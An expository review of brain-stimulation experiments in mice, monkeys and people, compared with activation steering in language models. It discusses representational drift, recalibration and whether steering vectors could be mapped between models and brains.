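These experiments give little evidence on whether a group of neurons chosen this week would still work next month. In *Striatal ensembles specify and control granular forelimb actions*, the researchers imaged the same neurons in an earlier session, but picked the ones to stimulate from a fresh recording made just beforehand. This is sensible if responses drift, but the experiment can't show whether neurons picked from the earlier session would have worked. In V1, preferred orientation barely changes over weeks, so groups chosen by orientation could plausibly last that long, though groups chosen by their response to a film might not.

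### When the same push has a growing effect

Repeated stimulation can also create a new pattern. Carrillo-Reid, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Imprinting and recalling cortical ensembles*, repeatedly activated sets of neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice. The neurons began to fire together on their own, and continued to do so on consecutive days. The stimulation did not disrupt existing patterns.

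In *Amplified cortical neural responses as animals learn to use novel activity patterns*, Akitake, Douglas and colleagues (2023) trained mice to release a lever whenever light activated neurons in V1. From the first to the sixth session that relied on the light alone, the neural response to the same light grew by a factor of about 1.7. The amount of light the mice needed to detect the stimulus fell to 37 percent of the original. In one mouse trained for about 90 sessions, the amount needed fell from 0.38 to 0.0002 milliwatts.

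Mice that received the same light without having to report it showed no such growth, so the cause was learning rather than exposure. The growth happened between sessions, and responses fell slightly within a session. On average, the cells' responses to ordinary visual stimuli did not change.

Adding a steering vector to a language model with fixed weights does not change the model, even after a thousand repetitions. But a strength of light that these mice could barely notice in the first week would have been far above their threshold some months later, so researchers who wanted a constant effect would have to keep adjusting the strength.

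The effect of stimulation also depends on what else the brain is doing. Dinh, Karami and colleagues (2025) gave monkeys identical light pulses while the animals looked at pictures or a blank screen. They reported in a conference abstract, *Visual stimuli amplifies the effect of optogenetic stimulation in the inferotemporal cortex*, that the pulses evoked significantly less activity when the screen was blank. A steering vector can likewise have different effects at different points in a conversation, although the added vector is always the same and only the later processing differs.

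### A network that chooses the electrode

Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, used an artificial network to decide where to stimulate a monkey's inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of visual processing whose neurons respond to complex objects such as faces. In early visual areas, experimenters can roughly predict the effect of stimulation because a neuron's position indicates which part of the visual field it covers, but position is a much poorer guide in IT cortex.

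They needed a network in which units have positions, because current from an electrode affects all the cells near its tip. They placed the units of each layer on an imaginary sheet and trained the network on images with an extra penalty:

penalty = 1 − corr(r, D), where D = 1 / (distance + 1)

Here r is how similarly two units respond to images, and the correlation runs over many pairs of units. The penalty is small when nearby units respond alike, as neighbouring neurons in the cortex tend to do. The researchers then simulated the effect of a current on a unit at distance d from the electrode as

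change in activity = min(30 + γf, 200) × e^(−d/λ)

where f is the number of pulses per second, γ converts pulses into activity, and λ is larger for stronger currents. The cap of 200 keeps activity within realistic limits.

The procedure had three steps:

- Two to four days before each experiment, two macaques looked at 4,000 computer-generated images while electrodes recorded from IT cortex. The researchers slid a simulated grid of electrodes over the network's sheet until its responses best matched the real ones. Each real electrode then had a partner in the network.
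- For each electrode, they generated sequences of seven images that gradually changed from one that should lower activity at that site to one that should raise it. They simulated the whole experiment in the network and picked the combinations of electrode and images with the largest predicted effect.
- The monkey saw one of the seven images for a fifth of a second, then chose which of the two end images looked more like it. On a random half of the trials, one electrode delivered 50 microamperes for 200 milliseconds.

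The researchers plotted how often the monkey chose a given end image for each of the seven images, and measured how much stimulation changed the area under this curve. In the first experiment, sites with larger predicted shifts tended to show larger measured shifts. The correlation was 0.58 in one monkey (95 percent confidence interval 0.20 to 0.89) and 0.53 in the other (0.16 to 0.85). The predictions therefore accounted for about a third of the variation between sites, though these estimates are imprecise. The network could partly predict which sites would work better than others, but the average measured shift was not significantly different from zero, so stimulating the sites it selected did not reliably move the monkeys' choices in the intended direction.

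In the second experiment, four months later, choices did shift in the intended direction (p = 0.043), by an average of 0.67 times the standard deviation across sites, but the predictions no longer correlated with the size of the shift. This experiment used only one monkey and nine sites, because the signals from the other monkey's implant had deteriorated too far. With nine sites, a correlation must reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant, so a true correlation as strong as the earlier ones would often have gone undetected.

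So neither experiment showed both accurate predictions and a reliable shift. The network also overestimated the effect of stimulation. Mehrer and colleagues did not test randomly chosen sites and images for comparison, so it is unclear how much the network improved on guessing. They can't run that test in these animals now, because both have had their implants removed.

A side analysis gives the most useful evidence on stability. The researchers fitted a linear map from the network to one monkey's responses recorded in February, then tested it on responses to the same images in June. It explained 18.6 percent of the variation, compared with 18.2 percent for a map fitted to the June data. This agrees with the stability of face-selective neurons in macaques and suggests that a map between a network and this part of the brain need not be refitted every week. But both maps leave more than 80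 percent of the variation unexplained, and a good deal could have changed there without being detected.

### Driving neurons with pictures and sentences

In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) pushed neurons in a chosen direction by making small changes to what monkeys saw, rather than by stimulating them with an electrode. On the first day, they recorded about ten sites in IT cortex while a monkey looked at more than 10,000 photographs. Overnight, they fitted an artificial network to predict the responses and used it to design changes to new photographs. They showed the monkey the altered photographs the next day.

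The goal was to shift activity along a chosen direction u, a vector of length 1 with one entry per site, and to leave everything else alone. If an altered photograph changes the activity by Δ, the intended and unintended parts are

intended = Δ · u

unintended = |Δ − (Δ · u) u| / √(n − 1)

where n is the number of sites. Dividing by √(n − 1) makes the two comparable however many sites there are. Suppose there are three sites, the target is to raise the first, and the activity changes by (3, 1, 1). The intended part is 3. The remainder, (0, 1, 1), has a length of √2, and dividing by √2 gives 1.

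The researchers measured change in units of σ, the standard deviation of a site's responses to ordinary photographs, so 4σ covers most of its normal range. In four experiments with three monkeys that targeted a combination of sites, the intended change was typically about 2.7σ, or about 2.5 times the unintended change. The ratio rose to 4.9 when they averaged over photographs, because the unintended changes pointed in different directions and partly cancelled. The alterations to the photographs were nearly invisible to people.

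A model fitted on one day could therefore still control neurons the next day, although the real changes were smaller and less precise than the model predicted. Drift is unlikely to be the main reason for this gap. When the researchers replaced the monkey with a simulated one that could not drift, the ratio of intended to unintended change was still about a fifth of the prediction, even with far more data for the fit. One night is also a weak test of stability, and the February map is better evidence.

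Gaziv and colleagues searched their model for a single set of pixel changes that would push neural activity in the same direction for every photograph, but the predicted effect was about zero. The pixel changes have to be different for each photograph, even when the intended direction of activity is the same. The team did not test whether the altered photographs changed what the monkeys perceived or did.

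Sentences can drive the human brain in a similar way. Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, scanned five people as they read 1,000 sentences. They then fitted a model that predicted the strength of the brain's response from the internal activity of GPT2-XL, a language model from 2019, and used the fitted model to search a very large collection of text for sentences that should produce especially strong or weak responses. In new participants, whose scans had not been used to fit the model, the sentences chosen for strong responses raised activity in the brain's language areas by about 86 percent relative to ordinary sentences, and those chosen for weak responses lowered it by about 98 percent. However, this method controlled only the average response of the language areas, and many different patterns of activity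 can have the same average.

### Artificial touch and light in people

The longest tests of repeated stimulation come from people with implanted electrodes, who can describe what they feel. Greenspon, Valle and colleagues (2024), in *Evoking stable and precise tactile sensations via multi-electrode intracortical microstimulation of the somatosensory cortex*, stimulated the brain's touch area in three people with spinal cord injuries. Each electrode produced a sensation that seemed to come from a particular part of the hand, and this location stayed stable throughout the study. Single electrodes usually produced only weak sensations, but using several electrodes that affected the same part of the hand together made the sensations stronger and easier to locate.

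The tissue's sensitivity is less constant than the location. Hughes, Flesher and colleagues (2021), in *Neural stimulation and recording performance in human sensorimotor cortex over 1500 days*, followed one man for about four years and found that he came to need less current to feel anything. Mice that learned to detect light in V1 showed a similar change, though the man's could also come from changes around the electrodes.

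In *Visual percepts evoked with an intracortical 96-channel microelectrode array* (2021), Fernández, Alfaro and colleagues report implanting electrodes in a blind woman's visual cortex for six months. The current needed to make her see spots of light stayed stable, and she could identify some letters when the researchers stimulated several electrodes together.

A fixed electrode can evoke the same sensation for years, even though the tuning of single neurons can change within weeks. The electrode drives many cells at once, and in these areas neighbouring cells represent neighbouring patches of skin or of the visual field, so the sensation will stay in roughly the same place even if different cells respond each time. This explanation gives little reason to expect similar stability in the hippocampus, where neighbouring neurons usually respond to unrelated things.

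Stimulation can also evoke richer experiences. Mehrer and colleagues cite a case in which doctors stimulated a face-selective area in a patient's brain and he saw faces on top of whatever he was looking at. That was a brief test before epilepsy surgery, so it doesn't show whether the same electrode would have produced the same faces a year later.

### What these methods can't set

A steering vector changes thousands of entries at once, each by its own exact amount, up or down. No method for stimulating a brain gives nearly this much control. Marshel and colleagues could target more than 100 neurons individually, but they needed a virus to make the cells light-sensitive and optical access to the cortex. Their light could make cells fire but not silence them directly. An electrode applies a single current to every cell within reach. Gaziv and colleagues put the number of neurons in a monkey's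 IT cortex alone at roughly 10 million, and they controlled about ten sites, each of which picked up several cells.

More beams or electrodes would not remove every limit, because neurons affect each other. When Gaziv and colleagues used their model to search for a picture that would produce the intended change and no other, they found none. Showing pictures could not fully separate the responses of sites that normally rise and fall together. Direct stimulation can force them apart at first, but the connections between cells then spread the activity further. In the experiment on licking, this spread allowed stimulation of two neurons to reactivate a group of 14, but it also means that an experimenter who sets the activity of two neurons does not choose how the other 12 respond.

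The implants wear out. Over the four months between Mehrer and colleagues' two experiments, 72 percent of one monkey's 1,024 recording channels became significantly less reliable. If stimulation has a weaker effect after that long, the electrode may have failed, the brain's own responses may have drifted, or the stimulation may have changed the tissue. Researchers could isolate the last possibility by stimulating one group of neurons every day and a similar group only on the first and last days.

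## Could activation steering be carried between a model and a brain?

Steering could be carried between a model and a brain in two ways. Researchers could use brain recordings from people to steer a language model, or they could push a person's brain activity along a chosen direction, either measured in that brain or translated from a model. The first requires only recordings and a map between brain and model activity, and researchers have tried it. The second also requires a way to produce the chosen activity in a brain, and no experiment seems to have done this with a language model's steering vector.

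### Steering a model with brain data

Lisa Thiergart, who co-wrote *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, and the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple used the funding site Manifund to propose an experiment. Since linear maps can connect two language models, they wanted to test whether a simple map could also connect a model to some aspects of human brain states.

Thiergart and Dalrymple planned to use fMRI, which only records brain activity, although their title, "Activation vector steering with BCI", suggests stimulation through a brain-computer interface. With a working map, researchers could steer a model towards the brain states of particular people, so that it represented those people's opinions better. Thiergart and Dalrymple also hoped to train reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during its training, to reproduce humanlike brain states while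 scoring.

The experiment seems never to have been run. Its budget was $244,000, and Manifund lists donations of $30,150. One funder, Marcus Abramovitch, later reported that the project had not reached its minimum funding and that work had not started. The experiment would also have provided little evidence about recurrence, because each of the 25 participants was to spend about an hour in the scanner. That might be enough time to fit a map, but not to check whether the map still worked a month later.

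Andric (2025), in *Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States*, tried a related idea with existing recordings. Twelve people had listened to 60 stories while sensors around their heads measured the magnetic fields that brain activity produces (magnetoencephalography, or MEG). Andric built the axes and steered along them in four steps:

- For each pair of sensors, Andric measured how well their slow rhythms (4 to 8 cycles per second) stayed in step over two seconds. The measure is |average of e^(i(φ₁ − φ₂))|, where φ₁ and φ₂ are the phases of the two rhythms. It is 1 if the gap between them stays constant and near 0 if the gap varies at random.
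- A regression then predicted these measurements from three properties of the words in the story: how common each word is, its part of speech, and how much the vectors from a GPT model changed.
- Andric averaged the predicted patterns for each word across people and looked for 20 axes along which the words varied independently.
- A linear map, fitted to a language model's activity, predicted each word's position on every axis. To steer along an axis, Andric added the map's weights for that axis, scaled to length 1, to the model's activity.

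The clearest result came from steering TinyLlama, a model with about a billion parameters, along a brain-derived axis linked to word frequency. This shifted how common the model's words were by 0.92 standard deviations, while steering along a random direction had no effect. An ordinary steering vector, computed from the 50 most and 50 least common words, produced a shift of 1.67 standard deviations. The two directions were almost perpendicular (cosine similarity 0.01). Of the two, only the brain-derived axis made the text slightly easier for a model to predict.

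The same axis had no effect in GPT-2. An axis that separated function words, such as "the", from content words had a measurable effect in all three models Andric tested, but in TinyLlama the score moved in the opposite direction.

The brain contributes less to these axes than their name suggests. Because Andric averaged the regression's predictions rather than the recorded activity, a word's pattern can reflect only the three text properties, weighted by how the brain rhythms followed them. Andric's own rebuilds show how much depends on those properties:

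| Change to the method | Correlation with the original axes |
|---|---|
| GPT vectors removed | 0.82 to 0.95 |
| GPT vectors replaced with older word vectors | 0.64 to 0.93 |
| Word frequency removed | 0.19 for the frequency axis |
| Part of speech removed | Below 0.3 for the axes linked to it |
| A stricter measure of rhythms in step, with four people | 0.74 for the frequency axis, about 0.35 to 0.48 for others |

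Andric accepts that the frequency axis reflects the frequency information used to build it. Every rebuild also used the same recordings, so the high correlations show that the axes stay similar under some changes of method. They don't show whether new recordings of the same people would give the same axes.

Averaging across people may also discard useful information. In *Riding Brainwaves in LLM Space*, Subramanian, Bettadapura and Sathish (2026) used scalp-electrode recordings from 30 people reading sentences. For each person, they fitted a probe that used a language model's activity to predict the strength of fast brain rhythms at each word. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.18 with the measured strength, compared with 0.02 for a single probe fitted to everyone. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that the directions these probes found in the model's activity could be used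 to adapt a model to the person wearing a headset, but they did not add the directions to a model.

Researchers can also use human data to steer a model without brain recordings. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) computes steering vectors from transcripts of people with aphasia, a language disorder that usually follows brain damage. Each vector is the model's average activity on these transcripts minus its average on transcripts from a control group. To be worth using for steering, brain recordings would have to offer something that such text lacks. In Andric's main test, the vector from text had the larger effect.

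### What steering would need from a brain

To use activation steering on a brain, researchers would need access to the relevant units, a contrast they could measure repeatedly, an intervention whose effects add to existing activity, a way to undo mistakes, and a direction in neural activity that keeps its meaning.

Access to the brain is very limited. The vectors in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* have 5,376 entries, while Minai, Soldado-Magraner and colleagues (2024), in *MiSO*, had 96 electrodes in a macaque's prefrontal cortex. On each trial, they passed a fixed current through two electrodes, which allows 96 × 95 / 2 = 4,560 different pairs. They summarised the recorded activity in four dimensions and chose a target in two of them.

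An artificial network learned the effects of about 30 percent of the pairs and predicted the rest. In three sessions, the pairs it helped to choose brought activity closer to the target than random pairs or no stimulation did. Minai and colleagues note that a pair that reaches a target in two dimensions may miss it once a third is specified. Pictures can also change activity in visual areas. In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, images designed with an artificial network drove activity at chosen sites in V4, a middle stage of visual processing, beyond its natural levels.

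The contrast is easy to measure in a model. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* measured the activity for the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a concept, then subtracted the average activity for 100 unrelated words. One run per word was enough because the activity has almost no noise.

In a brain, noise makes the measured direction inaccurate. Suppose the true difference between two conditions has length d, and each of N neurons varies independently from trial to trial with standard deviation σ. With n trials per condition, the cosine between the measured and true directions is roughly

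d / √(d² + 2Nσ²/n)

With 100 neurons, σ = 1 spike and d = 5 spikes, 20 trials per condition give a cosine of 0.85, or an error of about 32 degrees. With 200 trials, the error falls to about 11 degrees. Getting someone to feel suspicious in the same way 200 times is much harder than showing them a grating 200 times. Repetition can also change the response, as it did in concept cells.

The effect of stimulation should also add to the brain's current activity, as a steering vector adds to a model's activations. If it did, a given set of electrodes would change any starting state z to z + d, with the same d each time.

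Minai and colleagues' next project, *OMiSO* (2025), chose five electrodes at a time based on the monkey's brain activity just before stimulation. Including this activity improved predictions of the state after stimulation. Simple addition could also explain this improvement, because z + d depends on z. The monkeys given light pulses provide better evidence against simple addition, because identical pulses evoked less activity when the screen was blank, so d itself changed.

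It takes time to measure the starting state before stimulating. *Temporal Basis Function Models for Closed-Loop Neural Stimulation* (2025) points out that the measurement may not help if the controller responds after the activity has stopped being predictable.

Mistakes are easy to undo in a model with fixed weights. Researchers stop adding the vector and start a new conversation, and no trace of the push remains. They can also remove a direction from the activity altogether, as *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* does by replacing h with

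h − (h · u) u

where u is the steering vector scaled to length 1. A brain can't start again in this way. Turning off the current ends the direct stimulation but not what the brain has learned from it. The mice that learned to detect light in V1 became far more sensitive to it, and repeated stimulation can make neurons go on firing together. Researchers can't always push in the opposite direction either, because some methods can make cells fire but not silence them.

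### When the direction has turned

The remaining need is a direction that keeps its meaning. Suppose researchers measured a steering vector v of length 1, and the concept's direction has since turned by an angle t. A fixed push along v now has two parts:

on target = cos t

off target = sin t

They could make up for the loss by pushing harder. A push of strength 1/cos t gives the full effect but raises the off-target part to tan t.

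| Turn | On target | Off target | Strength for full effect | Off target at that strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.98 | 0.17 | 1.02 | 0.18 |
| 40° | 0.77 | 0.64 | 1.31 | 0.84 |
| 80° | 0.17 | 0.98 | 5.76 | 5.67 |

Turning the steering direction by 10 degrees hardly matters. At 40 degrees, the push still has most of its intended effect but also has a large unintended part. At 80 degrees, most of the push is off target, and pushing harder makes this much worse. The off-target part might do nothing if no receiving cell responds to it, or it might activate another concept.

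The calculation assumes that the receiving cells have adjusted to the turn. If they have kept their old connections, the old direction may still work, as it did in the young mice whose forgotten fear returned when light activated the original cells. Rates of drift for whole patterns give only a rough estimate of t, because v does not turn if both patterns it compares shift equally.

Recalibration can correct the direction of the push. Measuring the contrast again reduces the angle t to the measurement error, which is between 11 and 32 degrees in the example above. Another method is to fit a rotation Q from the old activity to the new and push along Qv. This works if the activity has mostly rotated, and it doesn't require the person to produce the concept again.

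Minai and colleagues used a rotation of this kind in *MiSO*. Each closed-loop session began with 100 trials without stimulation, which they used to align the day's activity with that of a reference session. The effects of stimulating an electrode varied from session to session, but less so after alignment. Predictions based on earlier sessions then guided the stimulation about as well as measurements from the same day. The comparison covered only five sessions, so it could have missed a moderate difference. The result shows that old measurements can become usable again, but it does not show how much the brain had drifted, because much of the inconsistency came from unstable recordings.

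Recalibrating the direction does not replace a dead electrode or correct for a change in sensitivity, which researchers would have to measure separately. It also can't help if the receiving cells now use the direction for something else. Researchers who steer models take a similar precaution. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, for example, researchers always measured a vector in the version of the model they steered.

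In a brain area that hardly drifts, t stays small without recalibration. In macaque IT cortex, a linear map from an artificial network predicted responses about as well after four months as a newly fitted one. Researchers could measure v there once and then concentrate on changes in the electrodes and the tissue. Mehrer and colleagues still made fresh recordings before each experiment, which also guards against changes in the implant. But IT cortex represents what things look like, and for human concept cells the evidence of stability covers about a day.

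### Language models as stand-ins for people

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab thought it infeasible to test AI-controlled brain stimulation on people, so they simulated it. *Simulating "Neural Integration" of Human and AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* uses a language model in place of the person, and a program called the AI-Symbiont reads and steers the model's activity.

*Simulating neural Integration*, the project's code repository, describes the experiment, in which Llama 3.2 3B received 20 scenarios, half with a deceptive role and half with an honest one. The program used a steering vector for deception to detect whether each scenario leaned toward deception or honesty, then pushed the model further in that direction or in the opposite one. Another model, Claude, rated the replies from 1 to 7.

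Pushing against the task did more harm than pushing with it helped. The researchers suggest that the risk from badly aimed brain stimulation may likewise exceed the benefit from well-aimed stimulation. The simulation can't establish this for people, because the program has complete access to Llama and its pushes have no lasting effect on the model. The imbalance may also come from the task, since a model already playing a deceptive role can become much less deceptive but only a little more so.

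The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* speculates about what steering would be like for a human. It suggests that a weak push would resemble an intrusive thought, which people usually find unpleasant but don't act on. A strong push would resemble obsessive-compulsive disorder or a delusion, causing distress and making the person less effective. On this view, a push strong enough to change what someone does would often impair them. The post predicts that the useful range between too weak and too strong will also shrink in more capable language models.

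The argument about humans is an analogy with no data behind it. The author did run a small test, trying to make Gemma 3 language models of different sizes call a caracara (a kind of falcon) an owl. Smaller models gave the wrong answer, but larger ones became incoherent first. The author suspects this is mostly because larger models store facts more redundantly, which is nothing like resisting a thought. One commenter saw no good reason to compare steering with OCD or schizophrenia. Another preferred a comparison with drugs, but the author replied that no drug makes someone believe they have a particular name.

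The human evidence described earlier concerns sensations of touch, spots of light and faces. These experiences don't closely resemble an intrusive thought or a false belief, but the electrodes were in sensory areas, and stimulation elsewhere might feel quite different.

### Would a map last?

The argument that a model's steering vector could be translated into a brain depends on the two having similar representational geometry. Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, found a match between language models and brain regions that respond consistently to a concept across sentences, groups of words and pictures. Freie Universität Berlin reports that a team led by Adrien Doerig used language models' representations of scene descriptions to predict brain activity in people looking at the scenes. A mapping from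 a model to brain activity can also carry over to new people to some extent, as it did in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*.

If a linear map A converts model activity into brain activity, a steering vector v in the model becomes Av in the brain, just as it would between two models. Researchers could fit A to brain recordings of a person listening to ordinary stories, then use it to translate vectors for concepts that the person had never produced on demand. They would then not have to measure a contrast hundreds of times.

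But the translation would lose a good deal. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) places the match in a space with few dimensions. If the match is confined to that space, any part of v outside it would be lost. Existing maps also fit imperfectly. Mehrer and colleagues' map explained 18.6 percent of the variation in one monkey's responses, which corresponds to a correlation of about √0.186 = 0.43 between predicted and measured responses. If we treat that correlation as the cosine of the angle between the intended and actual push, the push would be off by about 64 degrees, even before any drift. Noise in the recordings probably accounts for part of this error, so the true error may be smaller. The map also describes natural responses, which may not reveal all the effects of an artificial push.

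Drift, individual differences and adaptation are possible reasons to doubt that a map would last. Drift would make A out of date at a rate that depends on the brain area. To measure individual differences, Subramanian and colleagues compared probes fitted to different people. The probes' weights had an average cosine similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.82 for probes fitted to two halves of one person's session. The probes predicted pupil size, not brain activity, so these results are only indirect evidence about maps to the brain.

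Adaptation means that the brain changes in response to the device. *The geometry of cognition* (2026), a review of research on neural populations and brain-computer interfaces, states that little is understood about how a user and an interface adapt to each other. A person might become more sensitive to a push, as the mice did, or learn to ignore it.

The two positions are compatible. If a brain area's geometry lasts, researchers can update the map A to QA, where Q is a rotation fitted to ordinary activity, and drift affects only how often they must do this. If the geometry changes too, they have to refit A entirely. Individual differences make each person's first map more work to fit. Adaptation is harder to plan for because the steering itself causes it, so researchers can't tell from recordings made before steering how quickly the map will fail.
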